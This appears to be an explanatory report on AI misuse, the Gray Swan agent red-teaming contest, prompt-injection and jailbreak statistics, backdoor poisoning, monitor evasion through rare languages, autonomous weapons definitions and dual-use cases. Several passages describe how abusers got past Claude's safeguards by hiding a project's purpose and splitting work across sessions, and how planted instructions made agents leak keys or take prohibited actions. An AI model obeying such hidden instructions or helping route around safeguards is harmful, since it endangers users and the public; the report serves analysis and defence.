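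Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave Claude a general goal, such as finding customer data, and let it work out how to do it. In one case they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

These cases suggest that AI now replaces some of the specialist knowledge that hacking used to require, though they don't show how much. Nobody knows what the activist could have done without Claude. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group in the same report were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company, so some of their skill probably didn't come from AI. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical.

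A controlled experiment can measure uplift better because it includes people who work without AI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which non-experts wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure with viruses, some with the help of a leading model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high in the AI group (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9).

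Odds are not the same as probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would have been 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 4.7 to 9, a success rate of about 34%. The experiment measured written instructions, which are only one step towards a laboratory result. But it shows AI helping people who lack the relevant training, which none of the hacking cases can show.

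### Capability does not bring resistance by itself

One might expect a more capable model to see through more tricks. The largest public test of this idea was a contest that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with AISI and several leading developers among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest and its results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated settings, with tools such as databases and payment systems. In one setting, a shopping assistant had to refuse to buy a gun for a 14-year-old.

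Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. Every model eventually failed on every type of behaviour tested. The paper also gives success rates per session, which are higher, probably because a session could include several attempts.

| What the attacker wanted | Attacker talked to the agent directly | Attacker hid instructions in material the agent read |
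|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Instructions hidden in a document succeeded in getting the agents to take prohibited actions, such as making an unauthorised purchase, almost nine times as often as direct requests from a user.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. With a single try, the attacks produced 20% to 60% of the unwanted behaviours, depending on the model. Most models showed nearly all of them within 10 to 100 tries. These rates describe the models of early 2025. Gray Swan's more recent tests of Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 showed that current models resist hidden instructions much better.

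The contest is still useful for comparing models of different ability. More capable models were slightly harder to attack on average, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. The small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks.

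AISI compared the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from the contest succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so a straight line based on the GPQA scores would account for just under 10% of the variation in attack success. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, which could easily arise by chance among the contest's 22 models. The comparison also reuses the contest's data, so it doesn't independently confirm the first analysis.

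Some studies have found that more capable models are easier to manipulate. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) built small teams of agents that planned trips, wrote financial articles or developed software. One agent in each team secretly worked for the attacker and tried to talk the others into harmful actions, such as sending a message that asked for payment details. It succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, and more capable models were more likely to comply.

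In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction added to a document could make a model that sorts search results rank that document first. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, as Qian and colleagues had found earlier, although in one of Qian's case studies a large Llama model resisted better than a small one. Models that read the input with one part of the network and then write the answer with another were much more resistant. Yin and colleagues tested only two of these, both fairly small, so larger ones might be less resistant.

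A likely reason for these results is that a model that follows instructions better also follows an attacker's instructions better. A weak model may ignore a hidden order because it doesn't understand the order, or may try to obey and fail. Nöther and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the team carried out the harmful action, so their figures partly measure competence. Larger models aren't clearly safer from poisoning either, since Souly and colleagues used about 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested.

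### What developers gain by investing in safeguards

Developers can try to use a model's growing ability to make it more resistant to attack by giving it more time to reason before it answers. A model that thinks through a strange request has a chance to notice that something is wrong. Earlier research suggested that this helps, but the benefit was small in the 2025 contest. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly harder to attack, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

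Work aimed directly at the safeguards has achieved more. AISI's experts have found universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they have tested, but some systems now take much longer to break. For two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The experts broke the older system with a method that was already public and had to invent a new one for the newer system.

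The 40-fold figure compares only two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found that jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful requests are often much easier to find, and that some recent systems still fail against simple, widely available methods. The figure also measures the effort of the first person to find a jailbreak. If that person publishes it, others can start using it within minutes and continue until the developer responds.

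OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show that a model can become more capable and harder to abuse at the same time. Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests it refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI achieved this by training Astra specifically to resist jailbreaks, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. The company expects these protections to interrupt some legitimate work too, including the work of people who defend networks.

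Criminals' choice of models also suggests that safeguards matter. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable and best-protected models. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus instead. But Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, so some attackers may have used the stronger models without being caught.

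AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. It also gives an example of how progress can create new gaps. Many developers use a smaller, cheaper model to monitor conversations with the main one. If the main model understands a rare language or a code that the monitor doesn't, an attacker can use it to hide a request, so the developer has to improve the monitor as well.

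### More access, and the damage from a compromise

A company wouldn't let a chatbot that often makes arithmetic mistakes handle its payments. Once a model becomes reliable enough, the company has a reason to connect it to the bank account, and an attacker who deceives it can then steal money. AISI reports that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes work such as transferring assets.

One of Anthropic's cases shows how a criminal can exploit an agent's access. A Russian-speaking hacker who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies began targeting the AI industry in 2026. By planting instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automatic testing, the hacker got it to reveal its access keys, including keys to models from several providers. The hacker used these keys to run further attacks at the vendor's expense and targeted about thirty AI companies in four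 days. The hacker was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

Stolen keys also hide the thief's identity, because the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys.

A system's owner decides how much access it gets, so greater capability doesn't have to bring greater access. The vendor could have kept the keys out of its testing system, and a bank can let an agent prepare payments but have staff approve them. However, owners have a commercial reason to grant more access, since an agent that has to wait for approval saves less time. Neither AISI's finding nor Anthropic's cases measure how much the average damage from a compromise has grown, so this is the least well-tested part of the argument.

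### How better safeguards and more harm can go together

The number of harmful successes depends on three quantities:

harmful successes = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share of those that complete the task

Suppose abusers make 1,000 attempts with an older model and 1,000 with a newer one. The percentages here are invented for illustration.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
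| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 20%, or 200 | 5%, or 50 |
| Share of those that complete the task | 5% | 50% |
| Harmful successes | 10 | 25 |
| Harmful successes per attempt | 1% | 2.5% |

The newer model's safeguards let through a quarter as many attempts, but harmful successes rise from 1% to 2.5% of attempts because the model is ten times as likely to complete the task once the safeguards are bypassed. To keep the rate at 1%, the developer would have to reduce successful bypasses to 2% of attempts. If each success also does four times as much damage because the newer model has access to more valuable systems, total damage rises tenfold.

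Zero Energy is an extreme case of the same effect. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time even with its safeguards switched off, so the safeguards made no difference to the outcome. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so almost any attacker who got past its safeguards could expect to break into a similar network.

The effect has a limit, because no model can complete more than 100% of tasks. In the example, the newer model's success rate can double only once more. After that, any further improvement in the safeguards reduces harm from this task, although a better model may be able to complete harder and more damaging tasks.

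The success rate of a single attempt also understates what a patient abuser can do. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer notices and closes the account after three attempts, the chance falls to about 14%. Monitoring and account bans can therefore prevent as much abuse as better refusals, if the abuser can't simply open another account or steal somebody's key.

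### Defenders use the same models

The main objection to the argument is that it leaves out the benefit to defenders. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker, who can fix it before anyone exploits it. Anthropic gives this as its reason for continuing to release capable models, and its investigators used Claude to analyse data from the 2025 espionage case. During tests on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited two previously unknown ones, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

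Defenders have already made large gains. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the volunteers and companies behind Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Major technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update. As of early November 2026, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

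The lack of visible damage so far is the best evidence against the pessimistic conclusion that capable models mainly help attackers. But successful espionage can stay hidden for months, and the strongest models are only a few months old. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects incidents to rise sharply in the coming months because attackers can now find old weaknesses on a much larger scale. It doesn't think AI has led to new kinds of attack.

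Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Martin (2026) summarises the reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent can tell whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it has made a network safer. It also works on live systems, where a bad update can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to check each step.

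The Russian espionage group that stole the drone vision software benefited from having a clear signal. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware, and when one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it passed. Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise a hacking tool, because the attackers had to write a new one by hand, but this group had automated that work.

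Chismon's argument applies fully to installing fixes and responding to break-ins, but less to finding flaws before software is released. Before release, a software maker can let agents attack a test copy for as long as it likes, with the same clear signal an attacker gets and no risk to customers.

### What would decide who gains more

A fix protects only the organisations that install it, and publishing it can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. According to Anthropic, opportunistic criminals commonly race to exploit newly fixed flaws. If AI lets criminals turn a published fix into an attack within hours while a hospital takes a month to install it, faster discovery could leave the hospital worse off for most of that month. Defenders gain most where updates install automatically, as in web browsers, and least where equipment is old or can't be switched off.

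Attackers' ability to stay hidden will matter too. If models keep getting better at breaking in but not at avoiding detection, as Irregular's results suggest, organisations with good monitoring may be able to stop many attacks partway through. Zero Energy couldn't test this because it had no defenders. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which should better show how models perform against organisations that actively defend themselves.

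Defenders also need time with the best models before everyone else gets them. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and planned to extend it to more defenders. Defenders keep this head start only until somebody releases an open-weight model of similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

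The open-weight models offered little resistance to hacking tasks and were cheaper to run. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

If open-weight models also took four to seven months to match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release at the start of September 2026, one would do so between January and April 2027. It could take longer, since AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the latest jumps in ability. An organisation that needs a year to replace its vulnerable equipment would still be exposed unless the gap more than doubled.

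## What counts as an autonomous weapon

People give AI systems more access as they become more reliable. The most serious decision they can hand over to a weapon is what to strike. Governments have argued for more than a decade about which weapons make that decision themselves, and the answer affects which weapons any new rules would cover.

Suppose an army wants to destroy a tank near a bridge. It could use software in several ways.

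| Kind of system | What people do | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Find the tank through a drone's camera and steer the drone into it | Follows the pilot's commands |
| Automation | Enter the coordinates where the tank is parked | Flies there and explodes, even if the tank has left |
| AI that recommends targets | Approve the tank as a target and carry out the strike | Searches surveillance footage and suggests the tank |
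| Terminal guidance | Find the tank and mark it on a screen | Follows the marked tank over the last stretch |
| Autonomy | Launch a drone to look for tanks around the bridge | Finds something it recognises as a tank and attacks it |

The last row is the only one in which the drone can hit an object that no person has picked out. Whether a weapon is autonomous doesn't depend on how sophisticated its software is. A basic sensor can be enough to make it autonomous, and a very advanced model might do no more than recommend targets.

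### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) sets American policy on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the current version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, without further input from an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can monitor and override. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version had said "human operator", but the directive still defines an operator as a person.

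The directive also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The classification depends on who selects the target, so a missile that steers itself is semi-autonomous if a person chose its target. This wording may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

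A United Nations group of government experts (GGE) has worked on a common description of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, describes weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group adopted its final report in September 2026. Just before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the final description depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its main function or the purpose of its design.

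The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has since 2021 described autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the UN description but proposes two rules about targets. The first would ban autonomous weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", and the second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day can become a lawful target and then stop being one, and a weapon searching by itself might miss the change.

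The three definitions are similar, but states have argued over single words in the UN version. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the dispute over "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include the word because the definition might otherwise cover ordinary guided missiles. Britain, Switzerland and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so adding the word could leave some weapons outside the definition.

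Most states wanted to delete the word "lethal", but China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. Under the compromise in the December draft, a weapon still counts even if it is used only to injure people or destroy objects.

### Testing the definitions on hard cases

A simple landmine explodes without further human decision, and the soldier who buries it doesn't know who will step on it. The US definition, read literally, could cover it, so the Department of Defense excludes mines from the directive. The UN description probably leaves it out too, because a pressure plate can't identify anything and reacts the same way to a soldier, a child or a cow. But the Red Cross's proposed ban uses the language of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which covers mines that explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person".

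Some warships carry a gun that tracks incoming missiles by radar and can fire without waiting for the crew. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, so the crew may not have time to approve each shot. This gun is an autonomous weapon under both the US and UN definitions, even if a sailor can switch it off. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive allowed such supervised systems to defend ships and bases with people on them, provided the systems didn't select humans as targets. The gun would also satisfy both of the Red Cross's proposed rules.

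A definition of autonomous weapons determines only which weapons the rules are about, so it can cover both a widely accepted defensive gun and a drone that hunts people. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, several delegations stressed that a weapon can fall under the UN description without being illegal.

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. It has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls it arguably autonomous under the US definition. In den Bosch's explanation supports the same conclusion under the UN description, because the people who launch the Harpy specify a class of targets and the weapon determines which one to attack. The Harpy is older than today's image-recognition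 models, so a weapon doesn't need modern AI to be autonomous.

Terminal guidance does not make a weapon autonomous if a person selected the target. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target that the operator had selected, even after losing the radio link. Armies value this because jamming often cuts the link near the target. The US directive treats such a weapon as semi-autonomous, and the UN description makes an exception for specific targets that people have chosen.

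The exception becomes harder to apply as more time passes between the choice and the strike. Just Security imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If a tank can travel at speed v in any direction for a time t, it may be anywhere in an area of

A = π(vt)²

At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank can move 167 metres in 20 seconds, so a drone has to search about 0.09 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, the tank could be 10 kilometres away, and the search area would be 314 square kilometres. The drones would then have to look for anything resembling a tank, as an autonomous weapon does, even though a person chose the original formation.

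Ireland raised this problem in the final UN session, according to the machine-made transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026). Its delegate argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Bangladesh and Panama wanted the exception to cover only a "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine every member. The chair kept "specific group of targets" and recorded its meaning as a grouping that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. This definition helps with a formation that stays together, but it doesn't settle what the drones may do once the tanks scatter.

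Some weapons can attack with or without an operator's approval. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can find a target and complete an attack by themselves. In practice an operator has to approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites. Just Security therefore considers the Altius a potentially autonomous weapon that its users run as a semi-autonomous one. Under the UN test of capability, it would seem to count as autonomous even when an operator approves each attack.

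An advantage of the UN test is that changing a setting doesn't move a weapon in or out of the category. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a software update can greatly expand what a weapon can do, long after an army has bought and approved it. But the test also puts the weapons of an army that requires approval for every strike in the same category as those of an army that doesn't.

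### Two reported cases from Ukraine

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about a test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, reportedly in mid-2024. He said ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers, with no person involved in the final choice. If this happened as described, the drones were autonomous weapons under all three definitions, and the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would have prohibited their use.

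The only source for this account is Kokhanovskyy, who works in the industry that would sell such drones. Ukraine hasn't confirmed it, and officially the country doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal notes that drones operating without a data link may leave no video or operator logs. Without such records, it is hard to check the claim, and it would also be hard to investigate an unlawful killing.

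Small Wars Journal says a confirmed test would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, but an earlier case is disputed. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

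The evidence for the other Ukrainian case includes wreckage. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone, a Molniya, flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report, Kramer (2026) writes that Ukrainian officials and drone experts think operators programmed the drone to fly to that station. They think an onboard AI system then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, once the drone got close.

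Investigators found no antennas on the drones, and the group of about six that attacked that day sent no radio signals. Ukrainian officials say the drone's computer was unencrypted, so they could read its contents. They found terrain images for navigation and code showing which types of object the software was trained to recognise and attack.

The computer was a Jetson Orin, a newer model in the Nvidia product line that Russia uses in its Lancet munition. It costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs and said it makes the device for students, developers and start-ups. The company doesn't sell it in Russia, but resellers offer it widely.

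Some of these findings are stronger evidence of autonomy than others. A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but a drone that flies to programmed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. An onboard computer could be used only for navigation. The code is the strongest evidence, but the public account of it comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds that reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article doesn't show the one that killed the three civilians.

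Even if the Ukrainian account is right, it is unclear whether the drone was autonomous under the definitions. The operators picked one particular petrol station, so a lawyer could argue that they had selected a specific group of targets, the tanks at that station, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in American terms. But if they gave the drone only a class of object and a place to look, it chose its own target and was autonomous. Kramer takes the second view and contrasts the drone with earlier models whose pilots selected the target before AI took over.

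Ukraine is experimenting too. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said the country was testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. His statement makes Ukraine's official position a weaker reason to doubt the Chasiv Yar story, but doesn't confirm the story.

### Meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons care less about the exact definition than about the role people play. They call for "meaningful human control", a term with no agreed definition. It broadly means that a person understands an attack well enough, and has enough time and power to prevent it, to be responsible for the result. American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the US delegation to the UN described in 2016 as deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

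The UN drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise. Under the December 2025 version from the GGE on LAWS, people could exercise control before a weapon starts searching by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and by making sure they could deactivate the weapon in time. For example, an order might let a munition attack at most two radar vehicles inside a five-kilometre square within half an hour. The crew wouldn't know which vehicles it would hit, but they could check beforehand that no hospital or airport in the square used a similar radar.

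In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the legal scholar Sari (2026) argues that such preparation isn't enough to meet the legal duty to verify a target. Sari divides the duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law allows the attack, and identifying the individual person or object to be attacked. The crew can do much of this before launch. But the duty concerns the actual object the weapon strikes, and with an autonomous weapon nobody has identified that object yet. Part of the verification therefore has to happen after activation, when the weapon may be working alone.

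States also disagree about whether existing law requires human control. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross think it does, while the United States sees control and judgement as useful ways to comply. Russia accepts the need for human control but wants each state to decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting.

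A more basic objection is that a person can formally approve every attack without controlling anything. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the people marked had been marked by mistake.

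The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. The public evidence consists mainly of the officers' accounts and this denial, so it can't establish how carefully the army reviewed most targets.

Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon under any of the three definitions, because people approved the targets and carried out the strikes. But the protection that approval gives depends on how many of the software's mistakes the reviewer catches:

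wrong targets approved = targets proposed × error rate × share of errors missed

If the software proposes 1,000 people as targets and 10% are mistakes, a reviewer who catches 80 of the 100 mistakes still approves 20 wrong targets. A reviewer who only checks that each target is a man will approve nearly all 100, since most of the people wrongly marked as militants are probably men.

Speed makes this worse because a reviewer with 20 seconds can't study the evidence behind a recommendation. Trust can have the same effect even when the reviewer has plenty of time. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion over other evidence, a habit known as automation bias, and they have little reason to look again when the system has usually been right. The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap*, an opinion article, makes a similar objection to the recent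 US campaign against Iran. A US admiral confirmed that humans made the final decisions, but the article questions how much this means when an algorithm has combined 150 intelligence sources in seconds and a delay could lose the target.

The objection is weaker for the ship's gun, because the crew can decide in advance that anything approaching at the speed of a missile is a threat. It matters most when the decision depends on context, such as whether a man is a fighter, a medic or someone trying to surrender. An army could test its reviewers by adding known mistakes to the target list and counting how many they catch. If the reviewers approve nearly all the mistakes, the software is in effect choosing the targets.

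## Dual use: how civilian AI helps build weapons

Farmers, photographers and delivery firms buy drones that can track an object or fly a route by themselves. Armies want the same abilities and often get them from the same products. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, says it opposes any use of its products as weapons. Fighters have nevertheless used them on a massive scale in Ukraine and other wars, according to Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*.

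The US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term "dual use" in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction but also have peaceful uses. Export-control officials now apply it to any technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates it covers any technology with an acceptable main purpose and a possible harmful use that its developers didn't intend. These last two meanings only partly overlap. An army that plans its canteen menus with a chatbot is using it for a military purpose but harming no one, and a stalker who follows someone with a hobby drone has no military connection. A civilian drone turned into a weapon fits both meanings.

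Many ordinary products are dual-use. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of Toyota pick-up trucks, which were once the favourite vehicles of the Islamic State group. They argue that AI differs from trucks because it lowers the skill needed for some harmful acts, lets people carry them out on a larger scale and may enable new kinds of harm.

An AI-guided weapon can draw on four kinds of dual-use resource, and their suppliers have different amounts of control over them.

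| Resource | Civilian use | Use in a weapon | What the supplier can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, such as how to predict an object's path | Air traffic control | Hitting a moving vehicle | Almost nothing once it is in textbooks |
| Software, such as an open-source autopilot | Crop surveys | Steering a munition | Stop offering it, but not recall copies |
| Components, such as cameras and small computers | Robots and student projects | Recognising targets on board | Refuse a sale, though resellers may still supply the buyer |
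| General-purpose models | Writing almost any kind of program | Writing software for the weapon | Monitor requests and close accounts, unless the weights are public |

A general-purpose model can make the other three resources easier to use. The Jetson computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, was useless in a weapon until somebody wrote software for it. Writing that software used to require a trained engineer, but a model can now do some of the work.

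### Why one request seldom reveals its purpose

Suppose one engineer is building a drone to deliver medicine to a remote clinic, and another is building an attack drone. Both need software that keeps the drone steady in wind, follows a route, copes with a lost satellite signal, recognises something in a camera image and guides the drone to it. The programs differ mainly at the end of the flight, when only the delivery drone slows down. If each engineer divided the work into 20 requests to a chatbot, 18 of the requests might be the same for both drones.

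The chatbot's developer also can't tell from a request for software that recognises people whether the user is building a weapon, since rescue teams use drones to look for missing hikers. Other parts of the project, such as a command to detonate or a map of the front line, would be stronger evidence, but a careful weapons developer can leave them out of the conversation.

Sometimes even the person making the request doesn't know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme with thousands of employees, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Similarly, a freelance programmer hired to improve a drone's stability may not know what the drone will carry.

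### A guided rocket in Yemen

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes six cases involving conventional weapons (those that aren't nuclear, biological or chemical). In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which is designed to manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound.

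GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), an analysis from a research network on extremism and technology, places the group in Houthi-controlled territory and treats its work as a Houthi programme.

Claude did work that would otherwise have required software engineers. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. With Claude's help, the group adapted an open-source autopilot to run on the rocket's computer, a mass-produced part of the kind used in phones, and ran a flight simulation. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across sessions.

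Claude replaced one scarce kind of specialist, and the group supplied everything else the project needed, including a rocket, fuel and a launch site. According to Anthropic, the people in this case and the other three development cases already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it.

The group fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The failure is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's code, since a rocket can fail for many reasons unrelated to software. It also doesn't show whether Claude made a difference. Without Claude, the group might have taken another year to reach its first test, or it might have hired a programmer and reached it just as quickly.

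Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built an offline toolkit for simulating flights that needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software. The group can therefore keep testing new guidance code without any AI company noticing, and it still has whatever code Claude had written.

Anthropic's bans had similar limits in other cases. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so closing the consultant's account didn't affect it. Anthropic also banned a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days.

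### A drone swarm designed to attack without approval

In mid-May 2026, a small team in Russia began using Claude Code to build software for a swarm of drones that would work together and explode on reaching their targets. Anthropic believes the team members were freelancers with ties to a regional university and were not part of the Russian state. They claimed to have money from the Ministry of Defence and two state-backed technology programmes, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

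Claude contributed a much larger share of this project than it could have in Yemen, because most of the work was software. The team used it to write programs that coordinate the drones, guide them over the last stretch to a target and estimate where enemy drone pilots are. A small onboard language model was meant to decide whether to attack, keep watching or return to base. It could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. If the swarm worked as designed, it would be an autonomous weapon under all three definitions discussed earlier.

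The team supplied its own hardware and data. It trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, with objects labelled "enemy" or "friendly", and instructed the software to spare Russian equipment. It simulated missions around Ukrainian front-line cities, repeatedly using a fixed point in the Donetsk region as the target.

The team ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* notes that it is unclear whether the team ever tested the swarm in the field. There is no public evidence that any drone flew with the software.

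Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team. Eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work, so checking any one of those eight would probably have found nothing wrong. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the group, but it could not remove code that Claude Code had saved in the team's project files.

### The other four cases

Two of the remaining cases involved weapons software or specifications, and two involved buying goods and gathering intelligence.

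| Who used Claude | What Claude contributed | What the work produced |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in China, probably linked to a defence manufacturer | A specification for a system that aims weapons at incoming torpedoes, and criticism of a proposal in the role of a hostile reviewer | A proposal of more than 200 pages, a briefing and pieces of the software |
| A defence researcher in China | About 16 software modules for jamming radar and planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions of the software, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
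| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Searches for middlemen, price requests and tender documents | Emails that hid the final customer, and a largely automated purchasing office |
| A defence intelligence writer in China | Research on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials, including a 23-page report |

The procurement case shows how hard it is to judge intent from a single request. The manager wanted German-made magnetometers, instruments that measure magnetic fields, and said the customer needed them for biomedical work. Anthropic describes the price requests and supplier searches as "individually mundane". The evidence of intent was in other documents, written with Claude, in which the manager told a director how the purchases would get around European trade controls.

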